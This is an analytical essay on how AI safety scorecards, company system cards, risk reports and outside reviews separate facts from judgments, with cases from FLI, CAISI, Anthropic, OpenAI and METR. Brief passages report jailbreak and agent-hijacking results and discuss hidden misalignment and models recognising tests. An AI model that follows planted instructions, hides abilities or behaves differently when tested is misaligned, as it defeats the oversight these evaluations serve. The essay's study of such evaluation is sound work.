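The first statement is literally true, because a D+ doesn't exceed a C-. But readers will assume that at least one company got a C-. "No company got more than a D+" would be just as short and give the right impression. The Future of Life Institute corrected the number of companies on its website but repeated the line about the C- there. It could prevent such errors by having software copy grades from the results table into the text.

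Quotations need the same check. According to the full report, reviewers describe the weaker pledges as a "moving goalpost". The phrase is "moving goalposts" in the two-page summary and "moving the goalposts" in a news article. The meaning is the same, but at most one of these can be what a reviewer wrote. The phrase doesn't appear in the institute's fuller discussion of safety frameworks, so readers can't find out who used it or about which company.

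The remark that safety frameworks have been undermined "across the board" is easier to trace. One reviewer makes it about Anthropic's retreat in the fuller discussion, but the summary attributes it to "reviewers" and applies it to four companies.

### What survives in the press

That news article was Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published in July 2026. It attributes the claims about the goalposts and about the damage to safety frameworks to "the panel". One reviewer's opinion of one company had become seven experts' view of the whole industry. The reporter could not have noticed this from the summary alone.

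In other respects Axios gave readers more context than the institute's summary does. It named the four companies that didn't answer the survey, pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and printed a reply in which Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, which let businesses build in their own safety controls.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was the most careful of the articles compared here. It gave the correct grades for existential safety and the date when the institute stopped collecting evidence. It also warned that the scores come from expert assessments, not an audit, and don't certify how safely a model performs. When it described the reviewers' concern about military work, it added that this was the panel's assessment.

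Coverage of the two 2025 editions was more uneven. Perrigo (2025) reported for TIME on the July edition and on new ratings by SaferAI. The article opens by quoting a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety", but omits the start of that sentence, which mentions "modest progress by some companies" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025). It does include SaferAI's percentages for five companies and Google DeepMind's objection that the ratings miss much of its safety work.

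TIME also kept the caveat that SaferAI had made its method more detailed since October 2024, which explained some of the changes in scores. Semafor covered the same ratings but wrote that SaferAI "ran the same analysis" in 2024. Its readers would naturally attribute Meta's rise past Google DeepMind to the companies' behaviour, though the change in method might be partly responsible.

In December 2025, Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), which Fortune republished from Tech Brew, relied mostly on Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The headline quotes Tegmark's description of how the reviewers felt, and the article includes no reply from any company. It mentions that few grades were above a C, while Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earned A's and B's in three areas. Both statements can be true, but they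 leave very different impressions of the same results.

| Article | Findings that survived | Caveats that survived | Treatment of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, July 2025 | SaferAI's scores for five companies and the institute's main grades | The change in SaferAI's method; Google DeepMind's reply | Quotes the criticism but not the progress |
| Kulp, December 2025 | The ranking, approximate grades and number of survey responses | The institute's campaign against superintelligence | Mostly in the words of the institute's president |
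| Axios, July 2026 | Most overall grades, the weaker pledges and the survey responses | The institute's history of advocacy; Mistral's reply | Gives one reviewer's remark to the whole panel |
| eWeek, August 2026 | Scores, several area grades and the role of competitors in the new pledges | The evidence date; the lack of an audit | Marks views as the panel's |

None of the four articles describes what a company would have to do to earn an A. Neither does the institute's two-page summary, so a reporter in a hurry would have to look for the grading scales in the full report. One sentence in the summary on what separates a C from an A would give reporters something to quote.

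Headlines leave out even more detail than summaries. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* turned grades for company practices into a claim about which AI does the most harm. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, but those experts had given it a C+. Iowa Public Radio published *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) with a description that companies had "quietly" backed away. That word isn't in the institute's key findings, and Anthropic had published long explanations of its change. AFP did better by ending its headline with "think tank warns", which attributes the verdict to its source.

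Assessors can't choose these headlines, but they can address the mistake in their own first paragraph. The institute might write, "These grades rate companies' practices and do not show which AI model is safest to use."

### Rules from intelligence, climate science and medicine

In 2002, US intelligence agencies began their classified estimate on Iraq with the words "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version omitted "We judge that", which made an uncertain conclusion look like a fact. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised both the omission and the weak evidence for the conclusion.

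Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007, now requires analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. It also requires them to put their main message first, so they can separate information from judgment and still open with the conclusion. Another rule forbids analysts to put the likelihood of an event and their confidence in that estimate in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

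There is little public evidence on whether the directive has improved decisions. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested only whether people can reliably tell if a report meets the directive's standards. Fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but group averages were reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters. To check whether a summary keeps facts and judgments apart, an assessor of AI developers should therefore ask several people.

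The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It does this largely through conditional statements. In 2018 it reported that emissions pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C reach net zero carbon dioxide around 2050, but it let governments decide whether to adopt that limit. An AI assessor could similarly write, "If a company wants outsiders to be able to verify its safety claims, it needs an independent audit."

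A rule against prescription can also become a reason to delete inconvenient findings. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts of emissions by countries' income level, though the charts stayed in the full report. The charts were factual, but they could affect how countries share the cost of cutting emissions. If AI companies had to approve a scorecard's summary, they could remove findings in the same way.

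Readers can misunderstand even carefully defined terms. The IPCC assigns numerical probability ranges to terms such as "very likely", but David Budescu and colleagues found in 2014, with samples from 24 countries, that people took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside each term helped.

Many organisations that write medical treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE. Panels rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They separately grade each recommendation as strong or weak, after also considering harms, costs and what patients value. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the alternative is probably death, or give only a weak recommendation to a well-tested one if its benefits are small.

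Panels don't always use the distinction well. Paul Alexander and colleagues examined World Health Organization guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found that 63% of the recommendations were strong. More than half of those were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some may have been justified, since GRADE allows exceptions. But outsiders could find the mismatch only because the panels had published separate ratings for strength and certainty.

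AI scorecards would benefit from the same two ratings. The Future of Life Institute advises Mistral to publish a safety framework and xAI to build a substantial safety team. The finding behind the advice to Mistral is highly certain, because anyone can check whether a framework is public. The finding behind the advice to xAI, that there is "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team, is much less certain, because a company can have a team that it doesn't advertise. The institute might still recommend both strongly, but readers would know that the xAI finding is less certain and that xAI could refute it with a staff list.

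Recommendations should also be linked to findings about the particular company. The institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. One is to move from passive deference to "proactive safety research". But the institute lists "some proactive safety research built into products" among Z.ai's achievements. Perhaps Z.ai does too little of it, in which case the institute should specify how much more it expects.

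### A government evaluation and its press release

In 2025 CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. The American reference models responded to 8%. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

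NIST placed a statement by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, above these findings. Lutnick says the report is "clear that American AI dominates" and shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST rightly attributes this judgment to him, but he presents it as a finding of the tests. Tests of one Chinese company's models can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. A reader could accept every result and conclude instead that businesses should add their own safeguards when they use DeepSeek.

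Two claims in NIST's opening lines also go further than the results below them. NIST says that DeepSeek lags in cost, but the supporting figure covers only one American model, which costs 35% less for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified this model as GPT-5 mini. NIST also says that DeepSeek lags in adoption, but its only adoption figure is a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January 2025. DeepSeek could still trail its rivals after that growth, but the release contains no adoption figures for them.

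Some reporters broadened the conclusions further. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that the comparison revealed "that the United States is outperforming China". Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, described DeepSeek as "slower", although the press release contains no results on speed.

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, calls the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and cites Lutnick's statement as proof that it was industrial policy. He nevertheless accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and sometimes repeat Chinese government views. His main objection is that the government blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and downloading the model to run it yourself, which does not.

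This is a fair complaint about the press release, which warns of risks to consumers and national security without separating the two uses. The complaint doesn't affect the results on jailbreaks and hijacking, because a model that follows an attacker's instructions can do damage on any computer. Hartford also objects, correctly, that outsiders can't repeat tests on CAISI's private benchmarks, but keeping the questions private prevents developers from training their models on them.

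The American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, so his objection that CAISI left out other open models is only partly right. But the press release gives no separate results for gpt-oss, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to DeepSeek and how much is typical of open models.

CAISI has since used a better format in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each main topic has a table with separate rows for CAISI's overall assessment, its test results and the developer's claims, so readers can see who claims what. For example, the report quotes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 is roughly as capable at coding as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Below this, CAISI comments that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. CAISI also explains that it ran the model on its own servers and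 that Z.ai's online service might give different results. This explanation would have answered much of Hartford's 2025 complaint.

Other recent evaluations contain similar safeguards. CAISI shows results for DeepSeek's V4 model both on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report and on benchmarks that DeepSeek left out. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI warns beside the chart that the censorship scores aren't comparable with those in the 2025 DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since expanded the set of questions.

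### Do verdicts move companies?

An assessor might object that such careful wording makes a report less likely to change what companies do. An accurate report doesn't help if nobody reads it, and companies respond to embarrassment. A headline about an F embarrasses them more than a paragraph about findings and criteria, and the Future of Life Institute openly aims at "creating reputational pressure".

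Some evidence suggests that scoring changes what companies do. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which is a large change for a project run by academics with no legal power. Tegmark told Axios in 2026 that his institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and Kulp reports that he credited Google with becoming more open about its whistleblowing policy. Siméon Campos of SaferAI told Semafor that companies at first weren't even writing down their safety plans.

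None of this evidence isolates the effect of a verdict. In the transparency index, the new request for company reports may by itself have produced much of the information. Many companies wrote safety frameworks after promising governments in Seoul that they would. Tegmark and Campos run the organisations whose influence they describe. The survey figures are also less impressive than they seem. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. The number was still five in 2026, although the index covered one more company.

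The effect may not last either. Participation in the transparency index halved in 2025, and repeated low scores could convince some companies that taking part isn't worth the trouble.

Even if scoring caused all of the new disclosure in 2024, that wouldn't be an argument against a layered report. The transparency index already separates its layers more than most scorecards do, and companies can see exactly what to release to gain the next point. The pressure to disclose seems to come from public comparison with rivals, which a layered report keeps.

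Neutral reports in other fields have also had large effects. After the IPCC's 2018 report, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in June 2019 it wrote net zero by 2050 into law. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. Both bodies have advantages that an AI scorecard lacks. Governments commission the IPCC's work, and the GAO reports to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets.

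A nonprofit without such backing needs publicity, and a layered summary will probably get less of it. "Four AI companies make their pledges to pause conditional or weaker, reviewers say" is a duller headline than one about companies sprinting toward a cliff, a phrase Axios quoted from Tegmark. But Tegmark can still say that in an interview while the summary stays plain. Reporters would get a vivid quotation that is clearly his, and a company that disputes it would still have to answer the findings.

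Assessors could learn how much influence they have by following up on their recommendations, as the GAO does. In each edition, the Future of Life Institute could list its previous recommendations and record whether each company had acted on them, with a link to the evidence. This would show whether companies respond more to specific requests, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, than to broad ones, such as restoring credibility. It would also give reporters a new finding to report every six months.

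## Companies' reports on their own safety

When a company reports on the safety of its own model, it does nearly every job that a scorecard divides among several people. It chooses the tests, sets the threshold that counts as dangerous, decides what the results mean and announces the verdict. It does this for a new model in a system card, and in a risk report it argues that its models overall pose a certain level of danger.

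Outsiders need these reports because the company can test versions that nobody else can use. But the reports often mix facts and self-assessment in the same paragraph. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the two models have the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released, which anyone with the test results can check. It also says it now considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests. The incidents are facts, but rating the risk "low" instead of "very low" or "moderate" is a judgment that readers can't reproduce without knowing what each term means and how much weight the incidents were given.

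### One verdict in four parts

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's second threshold for biological and chemical risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes some of the results behind this conclusion. People worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

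| Part | Content | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Doing the same work without the model would have taken an estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it | Graders and participants |
| Threshold | CB-2 | Anthropic |
| Inference | The model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it misjudges which ideas are new and which technical details matter | Anthropic |
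| Verdict | The model has not crossed CB-2 | Anthropic |

The measurements already contain judgments. A feasibility score is an expert's opinion, and the 15-day figure is an estimate of something that didn't happen. Participants were also guessing when they said what they could have done without the model.

The measurements also support different conclusions. If a working day has 8 hours, 15 days is 120 hours, so a team that finished in 16 hours worked about 7.5 times as fast as it would have without the model. That speedup sounds alarming, but the best feasibility score, 3 out of 10, sounds reassuring. Two readers could accept all these numbers and still disagree about the danger. One who thinks it begins when a model saves experts two weeks of work would say that Mythos 5.2 has already reached that point, while one who thinks it begins when a team produces a workable plan would agree with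 Anthropic.

To choose between these verdicts, a reader needs to know which result would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz asks for this, although he agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. He calls the results a modest improvement, which is also a judgment, since the estimate of working days saved rose by 79%.

The inference is also less secure because, according to the card, teams had significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools and not necessarily from the model's abilities. If those problems lowered the feasibility scores, the same model could do better with improved tools. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, because it gives readers a reason to doubt the company's own conclusion.

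Anthropic also decides when to change its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance because the old one was vague. But readers who compare verdicts from before and after the change face the same problem as readers of an index with new indicators. The company can address it in the same way, by judging its models against both the old and the new threshold for one edition.

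### How "somewhat unlikely" becomes "very unlikely"

The August risk report presents its argument on misalignment as numbered claims, which makes the inferences easier to find. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, each of which reaches a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely, while experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

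Several weak arguments can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts by giving hidden misalignment a 50% chance, and each argument rests on evidence that is three times as likely if the model has no hidden misalignment. One such argument reduces the probability to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Four independent ones reduce it to 1 / (1 + 3⁴), or about 1%. But if a misaligned model that could pass one test would pass the others too, the last three arguments add little, and the probability stays near 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why calling hidden misalignment "very unlikely" depends on a judgment about independence as well as on the test results.

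Anthropic gives readers some help with this judgment by listing among the limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either could weaken several of the four arguments at once. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review may catch errors, but it isn't outside confirmation when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

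### What critics found when they checked

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, launched AISafetyClaims.org to compare companies' conclusions about dangerous capabilities with the evidence they published. His article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that the companies reported results that often looked strong, especially on biological and cyber threats, but usually didn't explain why those results meant that a model was safe.

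In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, meaning they had not yet crossed its "High" threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI may have had good grounds for "on the cusp", since answering questions is easier than making a pathogen. But it didn't say how it had reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

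Stein-Perlman also argues that the measurements were too low because the companies hadn't drawn out their models' full abilities. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. He thinks at least one of the tests behind this claim substantially understated what the model could do. If he is right, an outsider who accepted the company's threshold and reasoning would still reach the wrong conclusion.

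The companies soon stopped making the claim he had disputed. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. There is no evidence that his criticism caused the change, which improvements in the models are enough to explain. A company can support a claim that its model lacks these abilities by testing for them. If it says instead that the model might have them but that safeguards block their use, it needs evidence that the safeguards work and that nobody can steal the model. Readers therefore need to know which claim a company is making before they can judge its results.

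A broader sample suggests that unsupported claims are common. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and from 24 reports by the HELM benchmarking project. Only 38.1% were well supported, and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. Most publishers on Hugging Face have far fewer staff than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the percentages may not apply to the largest developers. The study measures whether a reader could tell if a claim is true, so an unsupported claim may still be true.

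### Standards that ask for separation

Companies in other industries have long published reports that mix facts with self-praise. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes the most widely used standards for sustainability reports. Its "balance" principle requires companies to report without bias and to represent their negative and positive impacts fairly. In its guidance on the principle, GRI advises companies to "distinguish clearly between facts and the organization's interpretation of the facts", and not to omit relevant information about negative impacts or overemphasise good news.

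GRI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for guidance. Reporting without bias is a requirement, but separating facts from interpretation is only guidance, so a company can follow the GRI standards without separating them, as long as its report is balanced overall. An AI company could treat the separation as a requirement by printing its interpretation under a separate heading in every chapter.

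OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already does something similar. Its contents list separates evaluations used to assess the company's "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology from "additional informational assessments". The sections on cyber abilities and AI self-improvement also set informational tests apart. Readers can see which tests OpenAI connects to a verdict, which they couldn't easily do with o3. The labels don't show how much each test counted, but they prevent a company from quietly relying on whichever result looks best.

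STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, is more specific. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society on what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological tests. The table applies STREAM's six groups of criteria to the Mythos 5.2 results that Mowshowitz quotes. The standard is mainly for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, so it only roughly fits an exercise with human participants.

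| STREAM group | What the quoted results contain | What else a reader needs under STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Two scenarios, on bacteriophages and rare earths | Which part of making a weapon each one represents, and what score would cause concern |
| Test design and grading | Graders scored feasibility out of 10 | Who the graders were, what separates a 3 from a 7, and how often they agreed |
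| Drawing out the model's abilities | Participants used Mythos 5.2, which has looser biology safeguards than Fable 5.2, and had trouble with some tools | Whether the model does better when the tools work |
| Model performance | The best feasibility score and an estimate of time saved | The average and the spread |
| Comparison | An estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, and participants' opinions | Results from similar people working without the model |
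| Interpretation | Strengths in research and analysis, weaknesses in judgment | What result would have changed the verdict, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed |

Most entries in the right-hand column are facts that Anthropic could supply without changing its verdict. The exceptions are the score that would cause concern and the result that would have changed the verdict. To state these, a company has to commit to a standard, ideally before it sees the results. Otherwise it can always decide that a higher score still isn't high enough to cause concern.

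Publishing the details is risky because a precise account of where a model fails at biology could help someone work around the failure. A company can reduce this risk by giving the sensitive details to a government body or an outside reviewer and telling the public what it withheld. The risk doesn't justify withholding the threshold, which describes a level of danger rather than a method.

### What the law asks for

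Lawmakers have started to require some of these disclosures. Their rules differ in whether they ask for facts, for judgments, and for whose judgments.

| Rule | Facts | Judgments | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Basic details of each new model, results of risk assessments in summary, the role of outside evaluators, serious incidents | Thresholds for catastrophic risk and an assessment against them | The company |
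| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | A published framework for managing severe risks | The company, with a new state office that reports on developers |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | A description of the model, test results and safeguards | Why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable | The company, whose reasons go to the EU's AI Office |
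| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Disclosures similar to California's | The conclusion of an annual independent audit | An outside auditor |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, using figures similar to those in Anthropic's compliance framework. But the law leaves each company to set the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk. Two companies could therefore both comply and reach different conclusions about equally capable models.

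California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In practice, this treats facts and judgments differently. "We ran this test and the model scored 30%" is either true or false, but "The risk is low" is much harder to prove false, and the exception protects a company that sincerely believed it for sensible reasons. Regulators will therefore find the prohibition easier to enforce against a report that states its facts separately from its judgments.

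The EU's code comes closest to the four-part split. A company that signs it has to describe the model, document its tests and explain why it accepts the remaining risk. It also has to give the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which Stein-Perlman found missing from the o3 report. But most of this goes to the AI Office. The code asks companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see a company's verdict without the conditions it depends on.

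Illinois adds an outside auditor's judgment. How useful that judgment is will depend on what auditors check. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass every year.

### What an outside reviewer can check

For now, companies mostly decide how outsiders review their reports. Anthropic's main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers how to select external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews should contain. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, may also request a review. In his commentary on the August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one and urges it to do so next time.

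METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is unusually informative because it rates the report's facts, reasoning and conclusion separately. The review examines the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The ratings below come from a version that METR wrote in anticipation of corrections by Anthropic.

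| Anthropic's claim | Information | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not applicable | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it had disclosed that five participants had first answered differently and that it had followed up with them. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. To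 be accurate, Anthropic would have had to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not answer directly. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

A bigger problem with the reasoning was that the lowest answer employees could choose, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could skew the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. Even a perfect survey about full automation would have missed the separate danger that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

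METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. "METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk is very low" is therefore true, but a reader would wrongly infer from it that METR found Anthropic's argument convincing.

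METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR published one review of the original report and another that took these changes into account. The corrections resolved the objection about information, but the significant objections to the reasoning remained in both reviews.

METR's fact-checking had limits too. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it partly relied on Anthropic's account of them. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. Outsiders would probably have noticed a veto, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way.

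### When the reviewer sees more than the reader

METR had much more access later in the year. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR collected evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research and drew its own conclusions. Mowshowitz summarises the estimate as a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

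Readers of this assessment get a verdict from someone other than the company, but they can't check all the evidence behind it. They can at least see from METR's list of redactions where evidence was withheld. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

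On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is high. But a company that reports only the low risk omits the finding that calls for action. Mowshowitz goes further in his commentary on Mythos 5.2 and rejects Anthropic's decision that this newer model had not crossed the threshold, but he accepts the company's verdicts on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment.

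Other reviewers check only the measurements. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of OpenAI's model before its release. One benchmark contained requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous biological material. An early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

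Outside testing clearly helped here, because the company fixed a weakness before the public could use the model. SecureBio tested the model but did not review OpenAI's argument that the release was safe. It received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. A company that writes "outside experts tested our model" should say what the experts tested, how long they had and whether they endorsed the company's conclusion about safety.

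*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. METR discloses more than most. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR also marks which evaluations it ran in partnership with a developer and which it ran without one, such as those of DeepSeek's models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see unreleased models has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay for the evaluation.

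*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for how much confidence an outside review can provide. The paper defines an audit as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, so an audit covers facts and judgments. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of limited duration in which the auditor depends fairly heavily on what the company provides. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper treats AAL-1 as roughly the best of current practice and AAL-2, which involves deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

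METR's review of the February report would be near the bottom of this scale, because METR worked from documents, summaries and answers that Anthropic chose to provide. METR's October assessment, for which it had extensive access to internal data, would probably rank higher. The levels describe how hard it would be for a company to mislead the auditor, not how demanding the standard is. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed a very weak framework. An auditor's report therefore needs to give both the level and the standard, and to state whether the company or the auditor chose the standard.

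## Critiques and accusations against a developer or an assessor

Critics, like assessors, can fail to separate facts, criteria and judgments. The developer or assessor they criticize then doesn't know what to correct, and readers can't tell whether a reply has answered the critique. It helps to sort objections by whether they dispute a fact, a criterion or a judgment, because each kind takes different evidence to settle.

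| Objection | What the critic has to show | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | A passage, date or test result that contradicts the finding | Anyone can check the source, and the assessor corrects the record if the critic is right |
| The criterion is wrong | What the assessment is for, and a standard that serves this purpose better | Facts alone can't settle it, but both sides can calculate whether the result changes under the other standard |
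| The judgment does not follow | That a person who accepts the findings and the criterion should still reach a different verdict | Someone else applies the same rubric to the same findings |

Many replies to criticism answer a different objection from the one the critic made, so they can be true and still leave the objection unanswered. For example, an assessor told that a standard is wrong may reply that the team applied it consistently, and a company accused of breaking a promise may reply that its product is safe.

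### EleutherAI's critique of the transparency index

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in October 2023 and covered ten developers. Later that month Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open language models. Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index attributed to the company Hugging Face and gave 53 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, whose inner workings are secret, got 48.

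The critics' clearest factual objection is to the index's finding that BLOOM-Z's developers hadn't disclosed who owned the computers they used. The critics say the BLOOM-Z paper gives this information. Readers can resolve the disagreement by checking the paper, which the critics say is linked near the top of the model's documentation.

The critics also infer that the index doesn't accept research papers as sources. The index team made a factual mistake if it overlooked the paper, but if it had decided not to count papers, it followed its own rule, and the critics should object to that rule. A published list of accepted sources would show which happened.

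*How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* reports that eight of the ten developers rebutted their scores when the index team let them. The error may have gone uncorrected because BLOOM-Z came from a collaboration. Hugging Face employed only 4 of the 19 authors, so its staff may not have known every detail.

The critics' main objection to the criteria is that releasing a model's weights and training data earns only 3 of the 100 points. They consider these the two most fundamental parts of transparency, because outsiders can't verify many of a developer's claims without them. A reader who mainly wants to know how a company treats its customers could reasonably disagree.

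The weight given to release can greatly change the scores. Suppose BLOOM-Z earned all three points for release and GPT-4 earned none. On the other 97 indicators, they would have 50 and 48 points, or about 52% and 49%. If release counted for 30% of the total instead of 3%, BLOOM-Z would score 30 + 0.7 × 52, or about 66, and GPT-4 would score 0.7 × 49, or about 35. The gap would grow from 5 points to more than 30. Weights often make little difference to a ranking, but they matter a great deal here because release is where open and closed models differ.

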